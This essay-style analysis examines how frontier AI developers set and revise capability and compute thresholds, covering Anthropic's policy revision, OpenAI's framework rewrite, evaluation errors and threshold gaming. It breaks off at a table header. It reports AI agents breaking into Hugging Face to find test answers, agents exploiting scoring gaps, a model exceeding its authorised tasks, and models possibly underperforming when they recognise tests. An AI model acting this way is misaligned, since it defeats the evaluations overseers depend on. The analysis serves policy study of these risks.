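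Anthropic says it could have defined levels 4 and 5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Version 3.0 instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, such as developing automated attacks on Anthropic's own systems that outperform the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals, but that they are not hard commitments. It also promises Risk Reports every three to six months on how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together, with outside review in certain circumstances. When it released the policy, it said that none of its models at the time required such a review.

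Outsiders can still ask some yes-or-no questions under this arrangement, such as whether a Risk Report came out on time. They can also challenge the reasoning in a report, as METR did in May when it found one of Anthropic's claims about automated research inadequately supported. But they can't point to a threshold that a model has crossed and ask why the company hasn't stopped.

### The criticism of Anthropic's retreat

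Zvi criticized the new version in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He noted that Anthropic could change it at any time, so everything depended on trust. He had also argued that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. He cited Wildeford's view that if Anthropic won't meet the standards it recommends for everyone, its experiment in self-governance has largely failed.

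The timing makes this criticism stronger. By its own account, Anthropic restructured the policy before its models reached the higher levels, where the promises would have been hardest to keep. A promise to pause is useful only if it still holds when the company would rather not pause, and Anthropic dropped this one before that point. The change could still be seen as honest, since Anthropic might otherwise have broken the promise later or interpreted it away.

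Calvin later included the dropped commitment in a list of complaints about Anthropic. He also listed the company's separate compliance framework for California, which he called weaker and said had no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in detail. Zvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei pointed to the company's support for SB 53, its aggressive biology filters and its decision to delay the Mythos model, all of which had involved some sacrifice. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but it doesn't answer the complaint that outsiders can no longer hold the company to a particular action.

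The dispute reached a wider public on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of using its reputation to win over investors, staff and the public while weakening its commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that they included the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as people who want AI to slow down and others who want it to speed up. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that the criticism centred on the February revision. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, argued that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments. Exame also notes that the statement is an accusation about Anthropic's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

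More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. The day after the statement appeared, Anthropic went public, raising more than $81 billion in the largest stock market launch on record. There was no clear sign that investors penalized it for the February revision, although nobody knows how much it would have raised otherwise. The threshold had made Anthropic answerable for its retreat before a large audience nine months later, but had produced no obvious sanction of any size.

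On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend) (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). So a company may pause even if it hasn't committed to doing so. But no published rule set out when the delay should start or the conditions for ending it, so outsiders could not argue that it came too late or was too short by Anthropic's own standard.

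### OpenAI rewrites its framework

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it had reduced the framework's levels to two clear thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". Sixteen months later, it announced it would change the framework again.

The announcement came on 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. Axios described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023, now that models were approaching or reaching the levels it described.

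It would be premature to call this a retreat, because the Critical threshold had just led OpenAI to accept restrictions that a company seeking only to escape its framework could have avoided. After the finding about Astra, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone used the model with tools, and it paused activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, and it cited both the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency.

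The direction of the rewrite is still worrying for anyone who values fixed lines. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before certain frontier training runs continue. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-backed arguments that a risk is acceptable, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that a framework to codify the practice was still in progress.

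By November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and at each stage reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. The company says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a board committee may oversee them.

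This fixes a weakness of the older design. A threshold tied to one capability can miss a model that is dangerous because of how it behaves, and a verdict reached just before release comes too late for a model that escapes during testing. In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). A rule based only on the model's hacking ability would not have led to that decision.

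But OpenAI hadn't published that bar in a form outsiders could apply. If it had released GPT-6.1 Astra, critics could have complained about the model's behaviour but couldn't have shown the company had broken a promise. The decision was also easier than some future ones will be. Zvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before, so it still had a very recent model to sell.

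### Whether exposure is enough

Defenders of published thresholds can read this record as a success. People noticed Anthropic's retreat only because it had published thresholds, and OpenAI's silence over Hugging Face was newsworthy only because the company had defined Critical. The thresholds also changed behaviour before anyone gave them up, as Anthropic's filters and OpenAI's precautions over Astra show. On this view, a company loses some credibility each time it retreats, and that is about as much as a voluntary document can be expected to achieve.

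The opposing view is that a threshold means little if the company that set it can change it. Companies generally reserve the right to do so. METR's comparison of safety frameworks lists plans for halting development and plans for updating the policy among the common elements. A company can therefore revise its promise to halt without departing from its policy. The experts whom the Associated Press consulted for *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) thought that both companies were trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

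I think the evidence favours this second view when keeping the promise would badly hurt a company's business. Published thresholds worked well for getting companies to add filters and monitoring, which they could do without much harm to their business, but poorly for preserving a promise to stop, which was the main reason to want a bright line. Nine months of criticism had not led Anthropic to restore its unilateral commitment by early December.

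It is also unclear whether the exposure required a yes-or-no capability threshold. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. When OpenAI announced the programme in November, critics compared the two within days. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four outside organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes existed yet and that it expected to deepen the access over time. Altman's phrase did not set a bright line, but it was concrete enough for people to notice the difference. Such exposure depends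 on a company making a specific promise, which can be a capability threshold or something else.

Competition gives companies an honest reason to redraw their lines as well as a self-serving one. OpenAI has complained that it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing its most capable models without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the remedy OpenAI proposed on 30 November, a set of shared capability limits that companies could exceed only after proving they have adequate safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. A shared line would be harder for one company to move, but the members could presumably agree to move a limit they all found inconvenient. OpenAI also wants the limits to be adjustable and leaves open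 who would enforce them, and outsiders can't verify the figures it has published on its preferred measure.

### If the law drew the line

The two views lead to different expectations about a threshold set by statute. If thresholds work through exposure, a statute should mostly add to it. A company that wanted a weaker threshold would have to lobby for it in front of legislators and opponents, instead of announcing a new version of its own policy. The most valuable provision might then be a duty to answer. For example, a company whose model had broken into someone else's systems could be required to publish a finding within 30 days, with reasons, on whether the model had reached the relevant level. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to address the Critical question directly in August, and the state wouldn't have needed to decide it.

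If the problem is that companies redraw their own thresholds, a statute should make a much bigger difference. Anthropic could not have released itself from a legal duty to pause. But this view also predicts that companies will try to change whatever rules they still can, including legislation. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, and Calvin objected to a draft federal bill from the company that would have overridden significant parts of state law. OpenAI says it wants Congress to adopt mandatory, capability-based national safety rules. Such rules would be a good test of the two views, since the company could not change the thresholds itself.

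The remaining effort would go into reaching the verdict. A statute that copied the words "of all severity levels" would have left the Hugging Face question just as open, and lawyers would have argued about it instead of journalists. Such a statute could also make companies less willing to answer "yes" when they are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards on uncertain evidence, at what it calls reasonable cost. If the same answer had legally obliged it to stop training, its staff would have had a strong reason to look for more evidence first, which they can always do in the zone of ambiguity.

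David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, thinks the debate needs to go beyond specific rules or new laws to the culture of the companies (Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). He has a point about verdicts, because people inside the company decide how hard to test a model and how to read an unclear result, and a legislature can't do that for them. But it can decide in advance what a developer must do when those people can't agree.

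## Wrong verdicts: measurement error, gaming and lines that miss the danger

A company can keep every promise it attached to a capability verdict and still release a dangerous model, because the verdict can be misleading. Testers may get the answer wrong, or they may correctly measure an ability that is a poor predictor of the harm. And once a duty depends on the verdict, the developer has a reason to keep the model's actual or measured capability just below the threshold.

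### Why testers miss capabilities

A false negative is a "no" for a model that has the capability. It usually happens because testers try less hard than later users will. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that testers may give a model less computing power at run time, fewer attempts, or weaker tools and scaffolding than users will realistically have. Small differences in prompt wording or test set-up can also change the score.

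The number of attempts alone can reverse a verdict. Suppose a model breaks into a system on 5% of its tries. A tester who runs 10 independent tries will see no success about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). An attacker who runs 100 has a more than 99% chance of getting in at least once. Alert defenders would lower that figure, but they cannot detect attempts the attacker practises on a private copy of the software.

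Experiments show that better elicitation can raise a score substantially. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (around the start of 2025), Turtayev and colleagues used simple prompting, ordinary tools and several attempts to solve 95% of InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles at high-school level. Two earlier teams had scored 29% and 72%, but the teams used different models, so elicitation explains only part of the gap. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect better by starting from one model. It found that an attacker with eight hours on a single high-end chip, rented for a few tens of dollars in total, could raise an agent's score on the same puzzles by more than 40% over its baseline.

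Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar pattern on a harder task, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), it varied how many tokens (fragments of text) a model could process during the attack. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no special skill. How much of the attack a model can carry out therefore depends on the token limit. A developer that tests at 10 million tokens can honestly report that a model lacks a capability, and be wrong about what it can do for an attacker who uses ten times as many.

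Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for its small model Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that models' growing awareness of being evaluated makes such results harder to interpret. Those scores measure conduct, but the same awareness could distort a test of ability. A model could deliberately perform below its ability, and its score alone would not reveal this.

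Developers can do a lot to address false negatives. OpenAI's testers already use the highest settings and a model variant that almost never refuses, which most attackers don't have. A developer could also publish the budget, tools and number of attempts behind each "no", and repeat the test when better tools appear. But a later "yes" comes too late for a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't take them back.

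### Why a high score can exaggerate

A false positive is a "yes" for a model that lacks the capability. A test can no longer distinguish a competent model from a dangerous one once models score near the maximum, as they did on the two tests OpenAI retired. Even a perfect score is weak evidence of the capability if the real task is much harder than the test. Ziosi and colleagues note that real tasks often have vague goals and take place in complex, interactive environments, which are hard to reproduce in tests. In biology, high scores on such tests left Anthropic in its "zone of ambiguity".

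A model can also get a high score without doing the task. The security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents exploited gaps in a scoring system instead of completing their assignment. Across 25 scenarios, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. A tester who doesn't read the logs could mistake a high score obtained this way for skill. But cheating can also show a different skill. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a hacking test. Submitting those answers would have made them look better at solving puzzles than they were, but the break-in showed a more worrying ability.

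OpenAI doesn't treat good results alone as proof of High capability, but it has still answered "yes" when it was unsure whether a model had reached that level. That is tolerable when "yes" means extra monitoring and filters, although the filters may block people who want to find flaws in their own software. A false positive does much more harm when "yes" means that development has to stop.

### Capability is only part of risk

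Engineers in established industries judge risk by how severe and how likely a harm would be. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues object that frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These capture the possibility of harm but often neglect outside factors, such as who the attackers are. As a result, companies haven't tied their safeguards to a concrete way an accident could happen, which makes it harder to justify the safeguards or decide how strong they should be.

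A rough formula shows what a capability verdict leaves out:

expected harm per year ≈ *N* × *s* × *q* × *H*,

where *N* is the number of attempted attacks, *s* is the share that get past the developer's safeguards, *q* is the chance that such an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the average damage from a success. A capability test bears mainly on *q*, and even *q* depends partly on how well the victims defend themselves. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and each attracts 1,000 attempted attacks. The company whose filters stop 99% of them lets 10 through, while the company that has published its weights lets through all 1,000. The expected harm differs by a factor of 100, but both models get the same "yes". A slightly weaker model with public weights could get a "no" and still be more dangerous than the filtered one.

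A good reply to this objection is that a duty needs a trigger somebody can observe before the harm occurs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls this the problem of "determination time". A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test the model's abilities only after building it and learn its effects on the public only after release. If the developer discovers after release that the rule applied, it is too late to require care with the training data. Capability tests measure something relevant while the developer still has time to add safeguards.

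A trigger based on the risk that remains after safeguards could also be circular. If good filters kept a model below the trigger, the developer would no longer have a duty to maintain them. It therefore makes sense to assess capability before safeguards. The European Commission takes this approach and refuses to let providers escape classification by pointing to their safeguards.

But this reply only defends capability as a reason to investigate and protect a model, not as a verdict that settles whether the model is safe to release. A capability verdict also misses dangers that don't come from an ability, such as the misbehaviour that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Ziosi and colleagues add that risks to fundamental rights may not show up in a model's performance.

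They also criticise developers for measuring added risk against different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each company asks only whether its new model is much more dangerous than those already available, the total danger can keep rising even though no single release looks like a large increase. OpenAI's framework largely avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

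### When compute misses capable models

Compute thresholds are even further removed from the harm. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers largely assumed AI would advance through more pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

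On 4 December 2026, Anthropic provided evidence that he was right. Co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with considerably fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

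This matters in California and New York because both states set their threshold at 10^26 operations. A model below it isn't a "frontier model" under SB 53, so its developer doesn't have to make that law's release disclosures for it, however capable it is. Anthropic would still be covered as a company if it has trained at least one larger model. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring compute. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations.

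Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the line to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. A lower number would cover more of today's models, but it would have to keep falling as algorithms improve. McCandlish thinks this progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

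### Staying just below the line

Anthropic apparently fell below 10^26 by training efficiently, but a developer could also do so on purpose. Suppose that a model's commercial value *V*(*x*) rises smoothly with its measured size or ability *x*, and that crossing a threshold *T* brings duties that cost *C*. A developer that would otherwise build a model at some *x* above *T* does better to stop at *T* whenever

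*V*(*x*) − *V*(*T*) < *C*.

A developer whose model would fall just above *T* gives up little value by keeping it just below, and saves all of *C*. If developers respond to this incentive, there will be more models just below *T*, and fewer just above it, than we would otherwise expect.

This kind of clustering occurs among French companies, which have to comply with many additional labour laws once they reach 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the laws cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, so even a modest burden can produce visible clustering.

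Some of those firms may have been larger than they reported. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (2022), Askenazy, Breda and colleagues argued that under-reporting explains much of the clustering. If so, many firms found it easier to misreport their size than to limit it. Similarly, an AI developer could build a weaker model or test a strong one less thoroughly, and the second option wouldn't reduce its sales.

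Letting companies decide whether a rule covers them makes the rule easier to game. Bommasani and colleagues cite research by Wright and colleagues (2024) on a New York City law that requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools but gives them wide discretion over whether their tools are covered. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. From the outside, they couldn't tell which of the others were breaking the law and which had decided that it didn't apply.

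*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that could let a developer improve a model without crossing a compute threshold.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on specialised data | About 2% better performance once this reaches 14.4% of the original training compute |
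| Model reuse | Trains a new model with the help of an existing one, for example by imitation | Up to 10 times less training compute |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training it | 20–76% less training compute |
| More computation in use | Lets the model work longer on each task | Roughly 100 times less training compute, in exchange for 100 to 1,000 times more computation in use |

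Taken at face value, the last row means that a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, could match one trained with 10^26 if its users paid for enough computation on each task. That would be an expensive way to serve millions of customers, but less of an obstacle for an attacker who needs the model to succeed only once. The paper's figures are rough because they come from experiments that weren't designed to measure savings in training computation.

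Legislators can close some of these gaps by changing what counts. The paper was partly about President Biden's executive order, which left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. SB 53 counts it, so a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned with another 15% totals about 1.09 × 10^26, over the 10^26 threshold. Europe's counting rules still let a developer reduce its count by training on synthetic data from a larger model. Neither law counts the computation customers use after release, and it's hard to see how a developer could add that up beforehand.

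There is no public evidence that a company has held a model below 10^25 or 10^26 operations to avoid these laws. This isn't surprising, because *C* is small. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, publishing a framework and reporting incidents is much cheaper than selling a worse model. A threshold that required a company to stop training would give it a far stronger reason to stay below the line.

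### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

The shared capability limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would be roughly that kind of threshold. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had already suggested in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* a way to measure progress towards them.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage it hasn't trained on and records the probability *p* it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over *n* tokens, the log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

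*L* = −(1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ),

so a lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and later below 0.8. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. That looks like a small improvement, but Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be.

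He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The main attraction is that nobody has to guess in advance which dangerous ability to test for. Perplexity has also remained useful for years, while ordinary benchmarks became too easy.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems. This stage can add a lot of ability while barely changing the loss.

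He illustrated this with OpenAI's own models, which he scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss between about 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. In Kaplan's words, loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", and a limit requires an upper bound. The blogger Zvi noticed the same problem over a longer period in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

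Kaplan also argued that labs could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making the model weaker (凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026)). The figures in OpenAI's post measure how well models predict the company's internal code, and Pachocki concedes that this is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. A lab could presumably get a worse figure, then, by training on less of whatever the test contains. Perplexity's long record offers little reassurance against this, because it comes from a period when every lab wanted the figure to be as low as possible, whereas a lab near a limit would want it to be high.

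Even without deliberate cheating, a limit on loss could push labs to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this would carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture later training and is hard to compare between labs that use different data. Kaplan would keep the loss data but add an index of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the labs. These additions would make the limit track danger better, but it would be less of a bright line because somebody would have to decide which measure matters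 most when they conflict.

### The cliff at the line

Even if everyone reports honestly, a threshold can treat two nearly identical models very differently. Bommasani and colleagues note that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries. A provider that trains a model with 9.9 × 10^24 operations normally avoids Europe's systemic-risk duties. One that uses 1.01 × 10^25 must meet all of them, although the extra 2% of computation is unlikely to make its model dangerous.

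Random error in a measure of ability can decide which side of a threshold a model lands on. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99 on the public version of the capabilities index, with an uncertainty range from 151.54 to 158.38. If a law imposed duties at 155, none would apply to Gemini 3 Pro, although its true score could easily be above the threshold. All of them would apply to a rival that scored 155.5, even though the gap between the two models is much smaller than the uncertainty about either. OpenAI's labels for GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex have a similar problem because the two models' test scores were so close.

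Defenders can point out that people accept cliffs in many other laws. Someone a day short of 18 can't vote, and few people want officials to judge each teenager's maturity instead. The unfairness is also limited if the duties are light, or if a law uses several thresholds with a small step at each. A margin for measurement error can reduce wrong verdicts, but it only moves the cliff.

### Which faults a probability would share

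Reporting a probability would not fix weak elicitation. If testers use too small a budget, the developer may report a 5% chance that the model has the capability when better testers would have reported 50%. An honest developer can allow for this by including doubt about the tests in its estimate, but only if it knows they might be weak.

Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts would also leave the mismatch between capability and risk, because a 15% chance that a model has a capability, like a "yes", doesn't account for attackers or safeguards. The mismatch comes from measuring capability instead of risk. A developer could estimate the probability of actual harm, but it could equally give a yes-or-no verdict on whether that risk is acceptable.

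Gaming would change more if duties increased gradually with the reported probability, because every developer would gain a little by reporting a slightly lower number. With a yes-or-no threshold, only developers near the line have much to gain from understating their results, so a regulator knows where to look. The French economists could detect clustering because they had data on very many firms. With only a few dozen frontier models, a regulator probably couldn't detect either kind of gaming from the pattern of results and would have to inspect the tests.

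The faults specific to yes-or-no verdicts are that they change abruptly at a threshold and so magnify small errors near it. If a testing mistake lowers an estimate from 52% to 48%, a reader of the estimate is barely misled, but a verdict with a 50% threshold flips from "yes" to "no". Far from the threshold, the same mistake doesn't change the verdict. The same problem returns when somebody attaches a yes-or-no duty to the probability. If a developer has to halt at 10%, a report of 11% triggers a halt that a report of 9% would not.

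A developer could avoid some of this by publishing a model's success rate at several levels of effort, such as 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens. Readers could then see whether performance was still rising when the testers stopped. A legislature that wanted to require a halt would still have to choose the budget and success rate that would trigger it.

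## The arithmetic of deciding yes or no under uncertainty

People can choose such a budget and success rate, and answer yes or no, without being certain what a model can do, as long as they fix a decision rule before the results arrive. A good rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, how much the tests can prove, and who should lose when a result is too close to call. The worked examples for each step use invented figures.

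### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a developer puts the probability that its model has a dangerous capability at *p*. If it answers "yes", it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the mistake costs C_FP, the cost of a false positive. If it answers "no", it is wrong with probability *p*, and the mistake costs C_FN, the cost of a false negative. "Yes" is the cheaper answer on average when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN.

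Solving for *p* gives the probability at which the answer should change:

*p*∗ = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Each cost is the loss compared with giving the right answer. C_FN is therefore smaller than the total harm the model could do, because it covers only the harm that a "yes" would have prevented, minus the cost of the safeguards.

In an illustrative example, unnecessary safeguards would cost $50 million and a missed capability would cost $1 billion, so *p*∗ is 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. A developer that puts the probability at 15% is 85% sure its model lacks the capability, but it should still answer "yes", because the expected cost is $42.5 million for "yes" and $150 million for "no". At 3%, it should answer "no", because the expected costs are $48.5 million for "yes" and $30 million for "no".

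By the same formula, any cut-off implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A rule that requires action at a 10% probability implies that a miss is nine times as bad. A rule that requires action only when the capability is more likely than not implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, which few people would say about a major cyberattack and an unnecessary filter. OpenAI is using a low cut-off when it answers "yes" because it can't rule a capability out, but it hasn't said what that cut-off is.

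The cut-off should also depend on what a "yes" requires the developer to do. If an unnecessary halt would cost $2 billion and a miss $10 billion, *p*∗ rises to about 17%. A developer could reasonably want more evidence before halting development than before adding monitoring, unless the halt would prevent proportionately more harm.

A developer and the public will often disagree about these costs, even if they agree about the evidence. In the first example, suppose the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the cost of a miss, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its C_FN is then $100 million, and its cut-off is 50/150, or 33%. At a probability of 15%, a developer that considers only its own losses would answer "no" when the public would want a "yes". False alarms also harm the public, since filters can block legitimate users. If that harm added $200 million to the cost of a false alarm,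 the public's cut-off would rise to 20%, and at 15% both would answer "no".

Measurement specialists can calculate how often a rule will produce each mistake, but they don't claim to know which mistake matters more. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), better known as JCGM 106, treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. The same reasoning applies to deciding how much worse one mistake is than the other. The developer knows the most about its model and what its safeguards cost, but most of the people a miss would harm have no say in the developer's decisions.

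A regulator could therefore set the ratio and leave the developer to supply *p*. But a developer that wants to avoid answering "yes" could report 4% instead of 6%, and such estimates are hard to disprove. A rule is easier to enforce if it is based on test results that others can reproduce.

### What a run of failures proves

*Illustrative example.* A tester gives a model 30 independent attempts at breaking into a system, and it fails every time. If the model's true success rate is *s*, the probability of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *s*)^30. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, the tester sets that probability to 5%:

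(1 − *s*)^30 = 0.05, so *s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

If a model fails all 30 of its break-in attempts, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 9.5%. A model that succeeds at that rate would still fail 30 times in a row about one time in 20. The chance that the true rate is below 9.5% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

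For *n* failures in a row, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Failures in a row, with no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Strong reassurance therefore takes a lot of testing. If each attempt takes 20 hours, 299 attempts take almost 6,000 hours of running time, although the developer can run many at once. A success rate of 1% isn't necessarily low, because attackers who make 1,000 attempts at that rate will succeed about ten times. A framework that covers whether a model "can" break into a system should specify how often the model must succeed, because no number of failures can show that the rate is zero.

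The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that all of them have the same chance of success. Repeated attempts at one task often aren't independent, because they share whatever is wrong with the prompt or the tools. Survey statisticians handle a similar problem, in which people from the same household give similar answers, by calculating an effective sample size:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

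where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* measures how alike the results on one task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the 30 failures came from five attempts at each of six tasks and *ρ* was 0.5, they would be worth about ten independent attempts, and the bound would rise from 9.5% to roughly 26%. If *ρ* was 1, they would be worth only six, and the bound would be about 39%. These are approximations, but they show why an auditor should ask how many different tasks a developer used as well as how many attempts it made.

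Good testing can also break the assumption of a constant success rate. Elicitation requires testers to improve the prompt after each failure, so the first attempt and the thirtieth test different set-ups. A developer could avoid this problem by improving the set-up first, freezing it, and then counting only new attempts on tasks it hadn't used for practice.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

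Most models solve some tasks in a test and fail others, so the developer has to compare a score with a line.

*Illustrative example.* A model counts as High if it can solve at least 50% of a large class of hacking tasks, and a tester tries it on 100 of them, chosen at random. For a model exactly at the line, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the score, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

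The simplest rule is to compare the score directly with the line. OIML calls this "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", because both sides bear the consequences of mistakes. When a score falls very close to the line, the verdict has up to a 50% chance of being wrong.

The alternative is a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the score at which the verdict changes. For 95% confidence in one direction, the margin is 1.645 standard errors, or about 8 points here. If the developer must prove that its model is below the line, it gets a "no" only with a score of about 42% or less. If the regulator must prove that the model has reached the line, it gets a "yes" only with a score of about 58% or more. (An exact calculation with whole tasks gives 41 and 59.)

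| Score on 100 tasks | No margin | Developer must prove safety | Regulator must prove danger |
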